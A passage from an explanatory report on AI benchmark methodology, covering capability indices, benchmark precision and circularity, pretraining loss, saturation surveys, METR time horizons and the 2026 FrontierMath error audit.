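| C | 172 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

A model at 150 on the index should score 50% on A and B and 10% on C. For A, the error is 2 × 0.05/(0.21 × 0.5), or about 1.0 index points. For B, the same calculation with a slope of 0.08 gives 2.5 points. For C, √(0.1 × 0.9) is 0.3, so the error is 2 × 0.08/(0.10 × 0.3), or about 5.3 points.

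A model at 174, the level of Claude Fable 5.2, should score about 99.4% on A, 87% on B and 55% on C. These are the errors at several levels:

| Capability (index points) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 5.3 |
| 160 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| 168 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 174 | 6.0 | 3.7 | 3.2 |

The three benchmarks' precision ranking at an index score of 174 is the reverse of their ranking at 150. At 168, just below the level of GPT-6 Astra, they are almost equally precise. A ranking by precision therefore holds only at a given capability level. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points per year, a benchmark can fall from first place to last in less than two years.

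The other methods could be misleading here. Ranking by leftover noise would tie A and B and put C last, although C is the best of the three for the newest models. A rank correlation over every model since 2023 would probably favour A, since most of those models score below 168.

Even C can't reliably separate the two leaders. Fable and Astra are 5 index points apart, and the error in the difference between two estimates from C is about 4.6 points. If the benchmarks' noise is independent, their information adds up, so combining them reduces the error. At 174, the error falls from 3.2 points with C alone to 2.3 with all three. At 150, it falls only from 0.95 with A alone to 0.88, because the other two add so little information.

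### An index that contains the benchmark

One objection to these rankings is that they are circular, since the index includes the benchmarks it is used to assess. In the example, A supplies 85% of the information about a model at 150. At that level, an index made from the three benchmarks would mostly restate A, so A would agree with it closely even if A measured something that no other benchmark does.

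We can estimate how much circularity raises a correlation. Suppose that *n* benchmarks are uncorrelated and that the index is their plain average. Each benchmark would still correlate with the index at 1/√*n*, because the index includes it. With 39 benchmarks, this is only 0.16. But few models have scores on all of them. The average model in Ho and colleagues' data had about 7 scores, which would give 0.37, and the minimum of four would give 0.5.

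Removing the benchmark before computing the index solves this part of the problem, but may not be enough if a closely related benchmark remains. Epoch AI's data lists the easier part of FrontierMath (Tiers 1–3) and the harder part (Tier 4) as separate benchmarks. An index without Tier 4 still contains the other tiers, which have the same style of question and perhaps the same errors in setup. It would be safer to remove the whole family. Ho and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in the fit itself. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without adding any information.

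Leaving a benchmark out of the index makes the index less accurate at the frontier, where few tests are still informative. Without C, the invented index would have an error of 3.2 points for a model at 174. Even a perfect new benchmark would then appear to be off by about 3.2 points, and one as good as C by 4.5, mainly because of the error in the index. The method is therefore more reliable for benchmarks that test levels the frontier passed some time ago than for the newest and hardest ones.

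Leaving a benchmark out of the index also doesn't remove all of the circularity. Ho and colleagues say their collection is probably biased towards fields such as mathematics and reasoning. A benchmark of a neglected skill would then agree poorly with the index, however well it measured that skill. Comparing the index with evidence from outside the collection, such as METR's time horizons, is a better safeguard, though METR's tasks are also narrow.

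### Abilities that one number hides

A high ranking means that a benchmark tracks whatever the other benchmarks have in common. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* investigated how much benchmarks have in common using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that account for the most variation between models. The analysis covered benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores.

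The first component captured about half of the variation. All the main weights were positive and fairly similar, so a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on the others. The weights also roughly rank the benchmarks by how closely they follow the common factor. GPQA Diamond came first with 0.30, followed by the coding test Aider polyglot with 0.29. FrontierMath Tier 4 had 0.19, but most models at the time were too weak to score much on it, so its low weight doesn't necessarily mean it is a poor test.

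Epoch AI compared the components with those from random data of the same shape. Only the first was clearly larger than chance would produce, and the second was borderline. The second component, which Epoch AI named "Claudiness", gave positive weights to tests in which a model works as an agent, such as operating a computer, and negative weights to vision tests and FrontierMath Tier 4. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

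The evidence for a second dimension is modest, as Epoch AI says. But the analysis may have made the scores look more one-dimensional than they are, because it filled in many missing scores with averages from models with similar results. This tends to smooth out the unexpected strengths and weaknesses that would reveal another dimension.

The same essay gives two possible reasons why a single dimension explains so much. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so any improvement helps everywhere. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores look almost the same in both worlds, but in a contingent world, a benchmark chosen as a stand-in for the index may stop tracking the other benchmarks as soon as developers change their priorities.

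Epoch AI partly addresses this by publishing separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, scaled to match the general one. In its example, a model has 160 in mathematics and 155 overall. The model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as one would expect from a model with a general index of 160, but less well elsewhere. A mathematics benchmark that seems noisy compared with the general index may track the mathematics index closely.

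Circularity is a bigger problem for the narrower indices because they use fewer benchmarks. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* notes that the mathematics index in Epoch AI's study of acceleration used four, two of which were parts of FrontierMath. By the calculation above, the correlation from circularity alone would be 0.5 with four benchmarks.

Researchers can also give each model several capability scores instead of one. With four skills, for example, every benchmark has a weight for each skill and one overall difficulty. A strong skill can then make up for a weak one, to an extent that depends on the benchmark. Unlike a single score, several scores can represent both a person who finds ARC-AGI's puzzles easy and GPQA's questions hard, and a language model with the opposite profile.

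Modeling several skills adds many unknowns. For a data set the size of Ho and colleagues', four skills would raise the number from 255 to 906, with still only 1,324 scores to estimate them from. Different sets of skills can also fit the same scores equally well, so researchers have to add assumptions, such as that a new release in a family of models is usually better than the one before. The names they give the skills are also interpretations. A more detailed model isn't necessarily better for judging benchmarks, because the extra skills may be poorly measured.

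### Does the choice of scale change the ranking?

The even spacing of the index depends on the choice of the logistic formula. This is a serious problem for claims about the speed of progress but a smaller one for ranking benchmarks. Stretching the scale near 174 would multiply every benchmark's error at that level by the same factor, so their order would stay the same, and rank correlations wouldn't change either. But comparisons between different levels, such as the claim that A at 150 is about three times as precise as C at 174, do depend on the scale.

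Replacing models' index values with their ranks, which discards the spacing between models, also changes the overall pattern little. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* reports a correlation of about 0.97 between the index values and the ranks.

A more doubtful assumption, according to the essay, is that all benchmarks follow curves of the same shape, differing only in position and steepness. If the real curves differ in shape, the fitted slope may be wrong at the capability level that matters to the user. For example, scores on a benchmark could rise steeply from 10% to 50% and then slowly towards 100% because the last questions are unusually hard. The logistic fit would average the two parts, understating the benchmark's precision for weaker models and overstating it for stronger ones. Plotting actual scores against the index around the relevant level is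 a simple check.

The essay also argues that the index and the models have developed together. Benchmark designers aim for tests that separate current models, and since 2024 they have concentrated on mathematics, coding and reasoning, areas that suit reasoning models. Benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes that average about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier ones, or about twice as steep without the penalty on extreme estimates. On this account, part of the acceleration in 2024 may come from a shift in what the index measures, though the essay calls the evidence far from conclusive.

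If it is right, rankings by precision will tend to favour recent benchmarks partly because they resemble one another. This matters little to a user who cares about coding or mathematics, but someone who wants a general measure should check whether a highly ranked benchmark also agrees with tests from other fields.

### Optimisation and selective reporting

Developers can train a model for particular benchmarks or publish only its best scores. Epoch AI acknowledges that training for benchmarks may lead it to overestimate some models. It also mentions some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, train for benchmarks more aggressively. The real gap between open and proprietary models may therefore be wider than the index shows.

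Developers can raise their index score most by inflating results on the benchmarks that track the index best. Suppose a developer raises the score of a model at the 150 level from 50% to 60% without making it more capable. This looks like a gain of 1.9 index points on A and 5.1 on B, which has a shallower slope. But the invented index gives A about seven times as much weight as B, so the inflated score adds about 1.6 points to the index if it is on A and only about 0.6 if it is on B. With dozens of benchmarks, both effects would be smaller, but their order would usually be the same.

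Training for the test can also distort the ranking of the benchmarks. If only one company trains for a benchmark, its models score higher than expected, and the benchmark's estimated noise rises. If nearly all companies start doing so at the same time, new models may score well above old ones. The fitted slope could then be too steep, making the benchmark look more precise than it is. The remedy is to compare scores on the benchmark with scores on fresh tasks of the same kind.

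Epoch AI runs many benchmarks itself and collects scores from independent leaderboards, which publish results whether they are good or bad. It says these sources reduce the effect of selective reporting. Anyone ranking benchmarks could test how much selective reporting matters by refitting the index without developers' own scores and checking whether their order changes.

### Comparison with pretraining loss

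Measuring capability without a benchmark avoids some of these problems. The main alternative is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training (lower is better). *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes it as a measure of how well a raw pretrained model can compress the information in text. No one has to select exam questions or settle an answer key, and because the loss is averaged over a large amount of text, it can reveal small improvements that a pass-or-fail test would miss.

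Loss can also provide a long, consistent record. OpenAI published figures for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out text from its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the logarithm of perplexity, a common way to express loss, fell by about 0.022 per year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 per year since. Few benchmarks give informative scores to both the first and last model in such a series.

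But loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems, write code and act as assistants. Kaplan's data show how much loss leaves out. The figures below are from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary. The index is Anthropic's own. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* describes it as Epoch AI's method with internal benchmarks added.

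| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | about the same for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about the same for all three Sonnets | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The three Sonnet models differ by 10 index points despite similar loss. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss to three decimal places but are 15.5 points apart, which is more than a year of progress at the frontier's recent pace. GPT-4.5 has by far the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models, but it ranks third among them on the index, 12 points below o3.

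Kaplan chose these models to illustrate a point, so they don't show how closely loss and capability agree in general. The index values are only loosely comparable with the public ones, although Epoch AI gives similar figures (142.7 for o1 and 147.1 for o3). Still, differences of 10 to 15 points are too large for noise or the choice of index to explain.

Loss has other drawbacks as a measure. As oaoage explains, each company measures it on its own code, so outsiders can compare two companies' trends but not their levels. An index can put models from different companies on one scale. Kaplan also warns that companies could shift the loss figure by changing how they arrange training or format the test text. And a limit based on loss alone might push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

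A faster fall in loss doesn't translate directly into faster progress in capability. Loss fell about seven times as fast after early 2026, but the ECI did not accelerate nearly as much. Claude Fable 5.2 has an ECI score of 174, about 6 points above Epoch AI's earlier trend for reasoning models, or roughly five months' progress. Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is a single data point. Kaplan proposes tracking several measures together, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and the extent to which AI speeds up AI research.

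## Surveys of leaderboards and how fast benchmarks saturate

A capability index needs a steady supply of benchmarks that still separate the best models. Two surveys from 2026 used scores published by developers and leaderboards to examine how many benchmarks do so.

### The saturation index

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, surveyed 60 text benchmarks. They started with the benchmarks in 61 evaluation reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large developers, and kept those that appeared in at least five reports and had a reasonably current leaderboard. They then added others to fill gaps, for example in languages other than English.

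*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* calls a benchmark saturated if its top models have statistically similar scores close to the highest score models can reach, and stagnated if those similar scores are well below it. In slides with the same title, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI as an example of stagnation that ended with a technical breakthrough.

The saturation index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the expected noise. For a score s (as a fraction) on a test with n questions, the calculation has three steps:

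SE(s) = √(s(1 − s)/√n)

R = (s₁ − s₅)/√(SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)²)

index = exp(−R²)

The first step is the usual formula for sampling error, except that it divides by √n instead of n. The second expresses the gap between the first and fifth models in standard errors. The third converts that gap into an index that is 1 if the two models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. The survey counts 0.7 or more as high saturation and 0.9 or more as very high. At 0.7, the gap is only about 0.6 standard errors.

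For example, on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, the best score in the survey was 99.2%, from OpenAI's o3, and the fifth-best was 98.2%. The square root of 500 is about 22.4, so the standard errors are √(0.992 × 0.008/22.4), or 1.9 percentage points, and √(0.982 × 0.018/22.4), or 2.8 points. Together they give a standard error of 3.4 points for the gap between the two scores. The gap is 1 point, so R is about 0.30 and the index is exp(−0.087), or 0.92.

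By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, and 14 of those were in the very high group.

### How much depends on the square root

Akhtar and colleagues use √n because test sizes range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. With the usual formula, the largest tests would have almost no noise and would rarely count as saturated. The square root makes the assumed noise much larger. The next table applies both versions to the five benchmarks that the survey works through in detail.

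| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, first to fifth (points) | Index with √n | Index with n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

With the usual formula, only LiveBench, a regularly updated test of mixed skills, would still count as highly saturated, and only barely. Akhtar and colleagues report that 18% of all their benchmarks stayed in the same category after this change, but the order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between the two versions. The survey is therefore better evidence of which benchmarks are more saturated than of how many are saturated.

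The true noise probably lies between the two versions. Related questions and differences in test setup make it larger than the usual formula implies. But Miller found that the 9,622 questions in DROP were equivalent to about 1,000 independent ones, whereas taking the square root gives 98.

The usual formula wouldn't work with the survey's categories either. If five models were equally capable and their errors were independent, chance alone would put the highest score about 1.6 standard errors above the lowest. If the noise were estimated correctly, the index would be about 0.07, which falls in the survey's low-saturation category even though the benchmark couldn't separate the models.

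Errors in the underlying data matter less. The survey lists GPQA Diamond with 564 questions instead of 198. The top five scores it reports range from 82.9% to 87.7%. They give an index of 0.80 with the wrong question count and 0.88 with the right one, so the benchmark counts as highly saturated either way.

### Age and test size

The survey's regression related the saturation index to about ten benchmark properties. Age and test size had the most consistent effects. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, and those with larger tests less so.

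Part of the effect of test size comes from the formula. If MATH-500 had 8,000 questions and the models' scores stayed the same, R would double and the index would fall from 0.92 to 0.71. This isn't a mistake, because a larger test does measure small differences more precisely. But the regression result partly reflects this assumption in the formula, and it doesn't show that models take longer to master large tests.

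The effect of age is modest. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were highly saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. If the three age groups are about equal in size, this 12-point difference has a standard error of about 16 points. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that the trend is not statistically significant on its own. The full regression explained 88% of the variation in the index, but a regression with this many predictors can fit 60 benchmarks closely yet predict new ones poorly.

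Several features that people expect to protect a benchmark from saturation, including open-ended answers and private questions, made no clear difference, though only four of the benchmarks were private. Multilingual benchmarks looked less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks written by experts seemed less saturated than others of similar age.

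### Why a survey can't explain saturation

Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers gradually adapt their models to any fixed test, which pushes the top scores together, but they say their analysis can't identify the mechanism. Older tests could be more saturated even without such adaptation. Designers usually aim a test at the models of their time, so a test from 2020 is easier for today's models than one from 2025.

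The survey also compares old and new benchmarks at a single point in time instead of following the same benchmarks as they age. Tests that saturated quickly and fell out of use may never have appeared in five reports, or may no longer have a current leaderboard. Their absence would make old benchmarks look more durable than they were. Developers may also stop reporting scores on an old test, so its top five no longer includes the strongest models.

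The 40 benchmarks with documented faults, such as wrong answers or leaked questions, were more saturated than the other 20. Models may exploit the faults, but age could also explain the difference. The faulty benchmarks were about 21 months older on average, which gave people more time to find faults in them.

A designer could separate these explanations by writing a large pool of questions, publishing a random half, withholding the rest, and testing new models on both halves for several years. The halves would start out equally difficult, so a growing gap in scores would measure the effect of exposure. If scores rose equally on both, the models would have become better at that kind of question.

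### The Benchmark Health Index

*Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rates 158 benchmarks using the scores developers reported for 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. The index has three components, each between 0 and 1.

**Discrimination** combines two measures of how far apart the models score. One is the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than 2% of the benchmark's observed score range. The other is the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, 91% of pairs differed by more than that 2% threshold, and the distance between the percentiles was 30 percentage points. After rescaling, these give a discrimination score of 0.66.

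Eighty percent of the **room at the top** component is 1 minus the average score, with stronger models counting for more. The other 20% uses the unweighted average, projected 30 days ahead along its recent trend. Humanity's Last Exam gets 0.63.

**Adoption** is the share of the 117 models with a reported score on the benchmark, again weighted toward stronger models. The researchers take the square root of this share, which reduces the advantage of the most popular benchmarks. Developers reported Humanity's Last Exam scores for 56 models, which gives a weighted share of 0.59 and an adoption component of 0.77.

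Each model's strength is based on how often it beats other models on benchmarks other than the one being assessed, to avoid direct circularity. The three components are weighted 0.33, 0.36 and 0.32, based on how much each varies across benchmarks and how little it overlaps with the others. Humanity's Last Exam has the highest total, 0.68.

This table shows some high-ranking and low-ranking benchmarks. The last column leaves out adoption and rescales the other two weights to add up to 1.

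| Benchmark | Rank | Discrimination | Room at the top | Adoption | Full index | Without adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 1 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming jobs) | 2 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| BrowseComp (hard web searches) | 4 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
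| ZeroBench (visual puzzles) | 7 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| AIME 2025 (school mathematics contest) | 16 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| GDPval-AA (professional work tasks) | 43 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 57 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| HumanEval | 113 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| GSM8K | 140 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
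| ARC-Challenge | 155 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

Zhu and colleagues checked the index against two groups of benchmarks. Well-known saturated tests averaged 0.23, and tests in active use at the frontier averaged 0.61. This is a weak check, because they chose the second group partly for still appearing in recent reports, which is also what adoption measures. They describe the result as face validity, meaning that the ranking looks sensible.

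The two surveys can give different results for the same benchmark. The first survey rates LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, as highly saturated, while the benchmark's sixth version ranks sixth in the Benchmark Health Index. The difference in versions may contribute, but so does the difference in method. The saturation index uses only the top five models, while the health index measures discrimination across every model with a score.

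Room for higher scores is also an ambiguous sign of quality. If a benchmark's questions were impossible to answer, every model would score 0% and the benchmark would get full marks on this component. Measuring discrimination would reveal this problem, because all the scores would be equal, but it wouldn't reveal that 30% of a benchmark's answer keys were wrong, since models could still differ on the other questions while the faulty ones kept all their scores down.

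### Should adoption count as quality?

When Zhu and colleagues left adoption out of the ranking, benchmarks moved by 11 places on average, and one moved by 66. In the table, AIME 2025 ranks far above GDPval-AA, although it leaves much less room for scores to improve and separates models only slightly better. Without adoption, GDPval-AA ranks above AIME 2025, and Humanity's Last Exam falls behind three of the other benchmarks shown.

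These changes suggest that adoption doesn't belong in a measure of quality. A test's questions don't change when another company reports a score on it, and a new benchmark starts with almost no adoption, however good it is. Developers may also prefer to report tests on which their models do well, and may keep reporting a test out of habit after it stops being informative, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge.

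Still, the adoption component partly protects the ranking from estimates based on too little data. Without it, HumanEval overtakes MMLU-Pro, mainly because HumanEval gets a perfect score on one of the two measures of discrimination. That score comes from only four models, whose six pairs all happened to differ by more than the threshold, while MMLU-Pro's result comes from 47 models. SWE-Lancer, which would lead the table without adoption, also has scores from only a handful of models.

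A direct measure of uncertainty would do this better. The index could show an interval around each benchmark's discrimination, or rank only benchmarks with at least 10 models, the minimum that Perlitz and colleagues recommend for comparing benchmarks. Adoption still matters to someone who wants to compare many existing models or link benchmarks in a capability index, so the number of tested models is useful as a separate figure.

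### How long recent benchmarks lasted

The surveys describe benchmarks at one moment, while score histories show how quickly a hard test can become easy. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, 14 months after its launch.

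That is faster than the logistic curve would suggest. With the slope of about 0.20 implied by Ihle and Bynke's example and progress of 14 index points per year, the best models should have taken about 2.1 years to go from 5% to 95%. The same curve predicts a score of about 71% for a model at 166 on the index, Astra's value that month. Astra may be unusually good at mathematics for its general capability, or the revision of the problems may have changed the curve. Either way, a benchmark's lifetime calculated from general progress can be wrong by a factor of two when models improve especially fast in one field.

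ARC-AGI-3 saturated even faster under one testing setup. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) reports that frontier models scored under 1% at the benchmark's launch in March 2026, although people could solve all of its games. By November, eight months later, the leading score was 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models but 79% with the standard one, which still left room to measure progress.

Some benchmarks saturate more slowly. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam rose by only about 31 percentage points in roughly its first 15 months.

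METR's measure of time horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed half the time, saturated in a different way. A time horizon has no upper limit like 100%, but METR estimates it by fitting a logistic curve to a model's results, as *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The estimate is reliable only if the model fails enough of the tasks.

METR's task set had few long tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the set from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Two months later, it tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports a result of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. When METR published the estimate in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

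The top of that interval is about 6.5 times the bottom, a difference of 2.7 doublings. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the earlier trend as one doubling every four months. At that pace, the interval covers nearly 11 months of progress. In January, METR (2026) described its usual error bars as a factor of about two in each direction, equivalent to eight months of progress, and said they were already wider for the newest models.

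This is a problem for safety assessments, which often need an upper limit on what a model can do. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish that limit. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The tests alone no longer supported that judgement, so METR also relied on trends from earlier models and information from Anthropic.

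Longer tasks can give benchmarks room to measure stronger models again, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. In November 2026, METR nevertheless published an update that used much longer and more open-ended tasks, under a title that describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of them useful. Models can still improve a great deal on that task, but scoring it requires expert judgement instead of an automatic check.

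### Is saturation a defect?

Akhtar and colleagues call saturation neutral. If models answer nearly every question on a valid test correctly, their scores show that they can do the task. GSM8K no longer distinguishes between leading models, but their high scores are useful evidence that they can solve school mathematics problems. Zhu and colleagues suggest keeping saturated benchmarks as basic checks, which could reveal, for instance, that a smaller or cheaper model has lost an ability people take for granted.

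A saturated test may make a task look solved when it isn't. Akhtar and Reuel consider saturation most harmful on benchmarks with known validity problems, because people may wrongly treat the question of whether models have a capability as settled. They are especially concerned about laws and regulations that name fixed lists of benchmarks, since officials often can't update the lists as fast as the tests become outdated.

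Whether saturation is a defect depends largely on whether the high scores reflect mastery, and the saturation index doesn't measure that. LiveBench has the highest index of the five examples above, 0.99, yet its best models scored only about 79%. They may be tied at that level because they share the same weaknesses, or because the last fifth of the questions is faulty. The index uses the highest score so far as the ceiling, so it can't distinguish either case from a solved task.

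Even scores close to 100% can hide failures, because most benchmarks report the average success rate. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026), by a team at Google, tested this with 544 questions that are easy for people, developed from questions that at least one model had answered wrongly. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When the researchers gave credit only for consistently correct answers, across repeated tries and close variants of each question, the same five averaged 86%.

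Such a rule widens the gaps between models. Suppose one model has a 96% chance of answering any question correctly and another has 98%, independently on every try. On a single try, they are 2 percentage points apart. If a question counts only when all five tries are correct, their expected scores are 81.5% (0.96⁵) and 90.4% (0.98⁵), about 9 points apart.

The stricter rule widens the gap from 2 points to 9, but it doesn't necessarily make the comparison more reliable. With 544 questions, the 2-point gap is about 1.9 standard errors and the 9-point gap is about 4.2. Averaging the five tries would also give a gap of about 4.3 standard errors, so in this idealised case the extra precision comes from the extra tries rather than from the stricter rule.

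The rule adds information that an average misses when models fail in different ways. Suppose one model always fails the same 4% of questions, and another has a 4% chance of failing any question on each try. Both average 96%, however often they take the test. Under the five-try rule, the first still scores 96%, but the second drops to 82%. Someone who can work around a known weakness might prefer the first model.

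Real models fall between these extremes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also reports an 80% horizon, the task length at which a model should succeed 80% of the time. This is shorter than the 50% horizon, so it stays within the range of METR's tasks for longer as models improve. A 99% horizon would stay within range even longer, but METR says measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

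## Audits, and benchmarks that outsiders cannot inspect

Broken tasks can distort a benchmark's scores, whether those scores are high or low, and they don't show up in a table of results. Finding them takes an audit, an inspection of the tasks, answers and scoring for errors. In 2026, audits of two popular tests of frontier models found faults in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath and an estimated 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test.

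### The FrontierMath audit

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024 with help from more than 60 mathematicians, according to Patricia Miller (2026) in *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors*. Expert mathematicians checked whether each problem was correct and unambiguous. Epoch AI also arranged second reviews of a random subsample, which found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. Epoch AI considered this rate similar to that of other major machine-learning benchmarks. Miller gives another early estimate, of 7% to 10%.

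The true rate was several times higher. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI warned in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed most of the flags were valid, but wanted to complete a human review before releasing new scores. Version 2 followed on 12 June. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives these numbers:

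| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

Epoch AI corrected or removed 147 of the 350 problems (42%). If that many were faulty during the second reviews, those reviews caught only about one error in eight. The two figures may not be directly comparable, but errors in such problems are hard to spot. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days, so a reviewer who reads a solution without redoing it can easily miss a mistake.

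Models' answers sometimes expose errors that reviewers miss. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, one of the public sample problems was misstated, and several models had been correctly solving it as written.

Scores rose sharply after the revision, although the models stayed in a similar order. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 went from about 35% on the old Tier 4 to 73% on the new one. If two Tier 4 problems were public both times, it solved 17 of 48 private problems before the revision and 30 of 41 after. Removing seven unsolved problems would have raised its score only to 41%, so most of the rise must come from the 12 corrected problems, nearly all of which it probably solved. Even solving all 12 would bring its total to only 29, so luck or a change in the setup may have added a little.

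The errors also lowered the highest possible score on the old Tier 4. Only 31 of its 50 problems were sound, so a model that never matched a faulty answer could score at most about 62%. GPT-5.5 scored 35%, which means it had solved more than half of the problems it could get credit for, even though the score made most of the tier look too hard for it.

### How errors affect levels and rankings

A simple formula shows why the order of the models could survive so many errors. Let *f* be the share of faulty questions, *p* a model's accuracy on the sound ones, and *m* the rate at which its answers match the faulty keys. Then

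score = (1 − *f*)*p* + *fm*

FrontierMath's answers are mostly numbers or formulas, so a model rarely matches a wrong one by accident and *m* is close to zero. Every score then shrinks by the same factor. With *f* at 42%, models that solve 50% and 80% of the sound problems score 29% and 46%. The better model still leads, but the gap shrinks from 30 points to 17. The benchmark's 350 problems also separate models only as well as 203 sound ones would.

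The order changes when models match faulty keys at different rates. Suppose that model A is better than model B on the sound questions. B still gets the higher score if

*f*(*m*_B − *m*_A) > (1 − *f*)(*p*_A − *p*_B)

With 42% of the keys wrong, B can overcome a 10-point deficit by matching the wrong keys 14 percentage points more often than A. With 5% wrong, B cannot overcome a 10-point deficit, but it can overcome a 1-point deficit by matching the wrong keys 19 points more often. Rankings are therefore most fragile on nearly saturated tests, where leads are small and most of the remaining failures may come from faulty questions.

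Models can differ in *m* for several reasons. On a multiple-choice test, some will pick the wrong option that the key marks as correct. A model that saw the questions and answers in training may have memorised the wrong answers and so gain from the errors. Grading software may also reject correct answers in one model's usual format while accepting another's. If most of the faulty questions are in a subject where one model is unusually strong, the errors can favour the other models even when none matches a wrong key.

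Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) report in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* that about 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a school mathematics test, are invalid. They also report that DeepSeek-R1 rose from the third-lowest score to second place after the test was revised.

### Finding faulty questions from the pattern of answers

A benchmark with thousands of questions has too many for experts to read them all. Truong and colleagues at Stanford University developed a statistical method for choosing which questions experts should read first. It needs only a table of which models answered which questions correctly.

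They start from the usual practice of summarising a model by its average score. If that average captures everything the answers reveal about the model's ability, then a single ability must govern every question, and the questions must follow Rasch's model, in which all have the same slope. Any two questions should then be positively correlated, because a more capable model is more likely to get each of them right. A question that weak models tend to get right and strong models tend to get wrong breaks this rule, possibly because its answer key is wrong.

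To find faulty questions, Truong and colleagues mainly use each question's average correlation with all the others. They calculate it with the tetrachoric correlation, which assumes that a right or wrong answer reflects whether a continuous skill is above or below a threshold. They also tried a question's correlation with the total score, and a third measure that compares its links to other questions with those expected by chance. Each measure flagged some faulty questions that the others missed.

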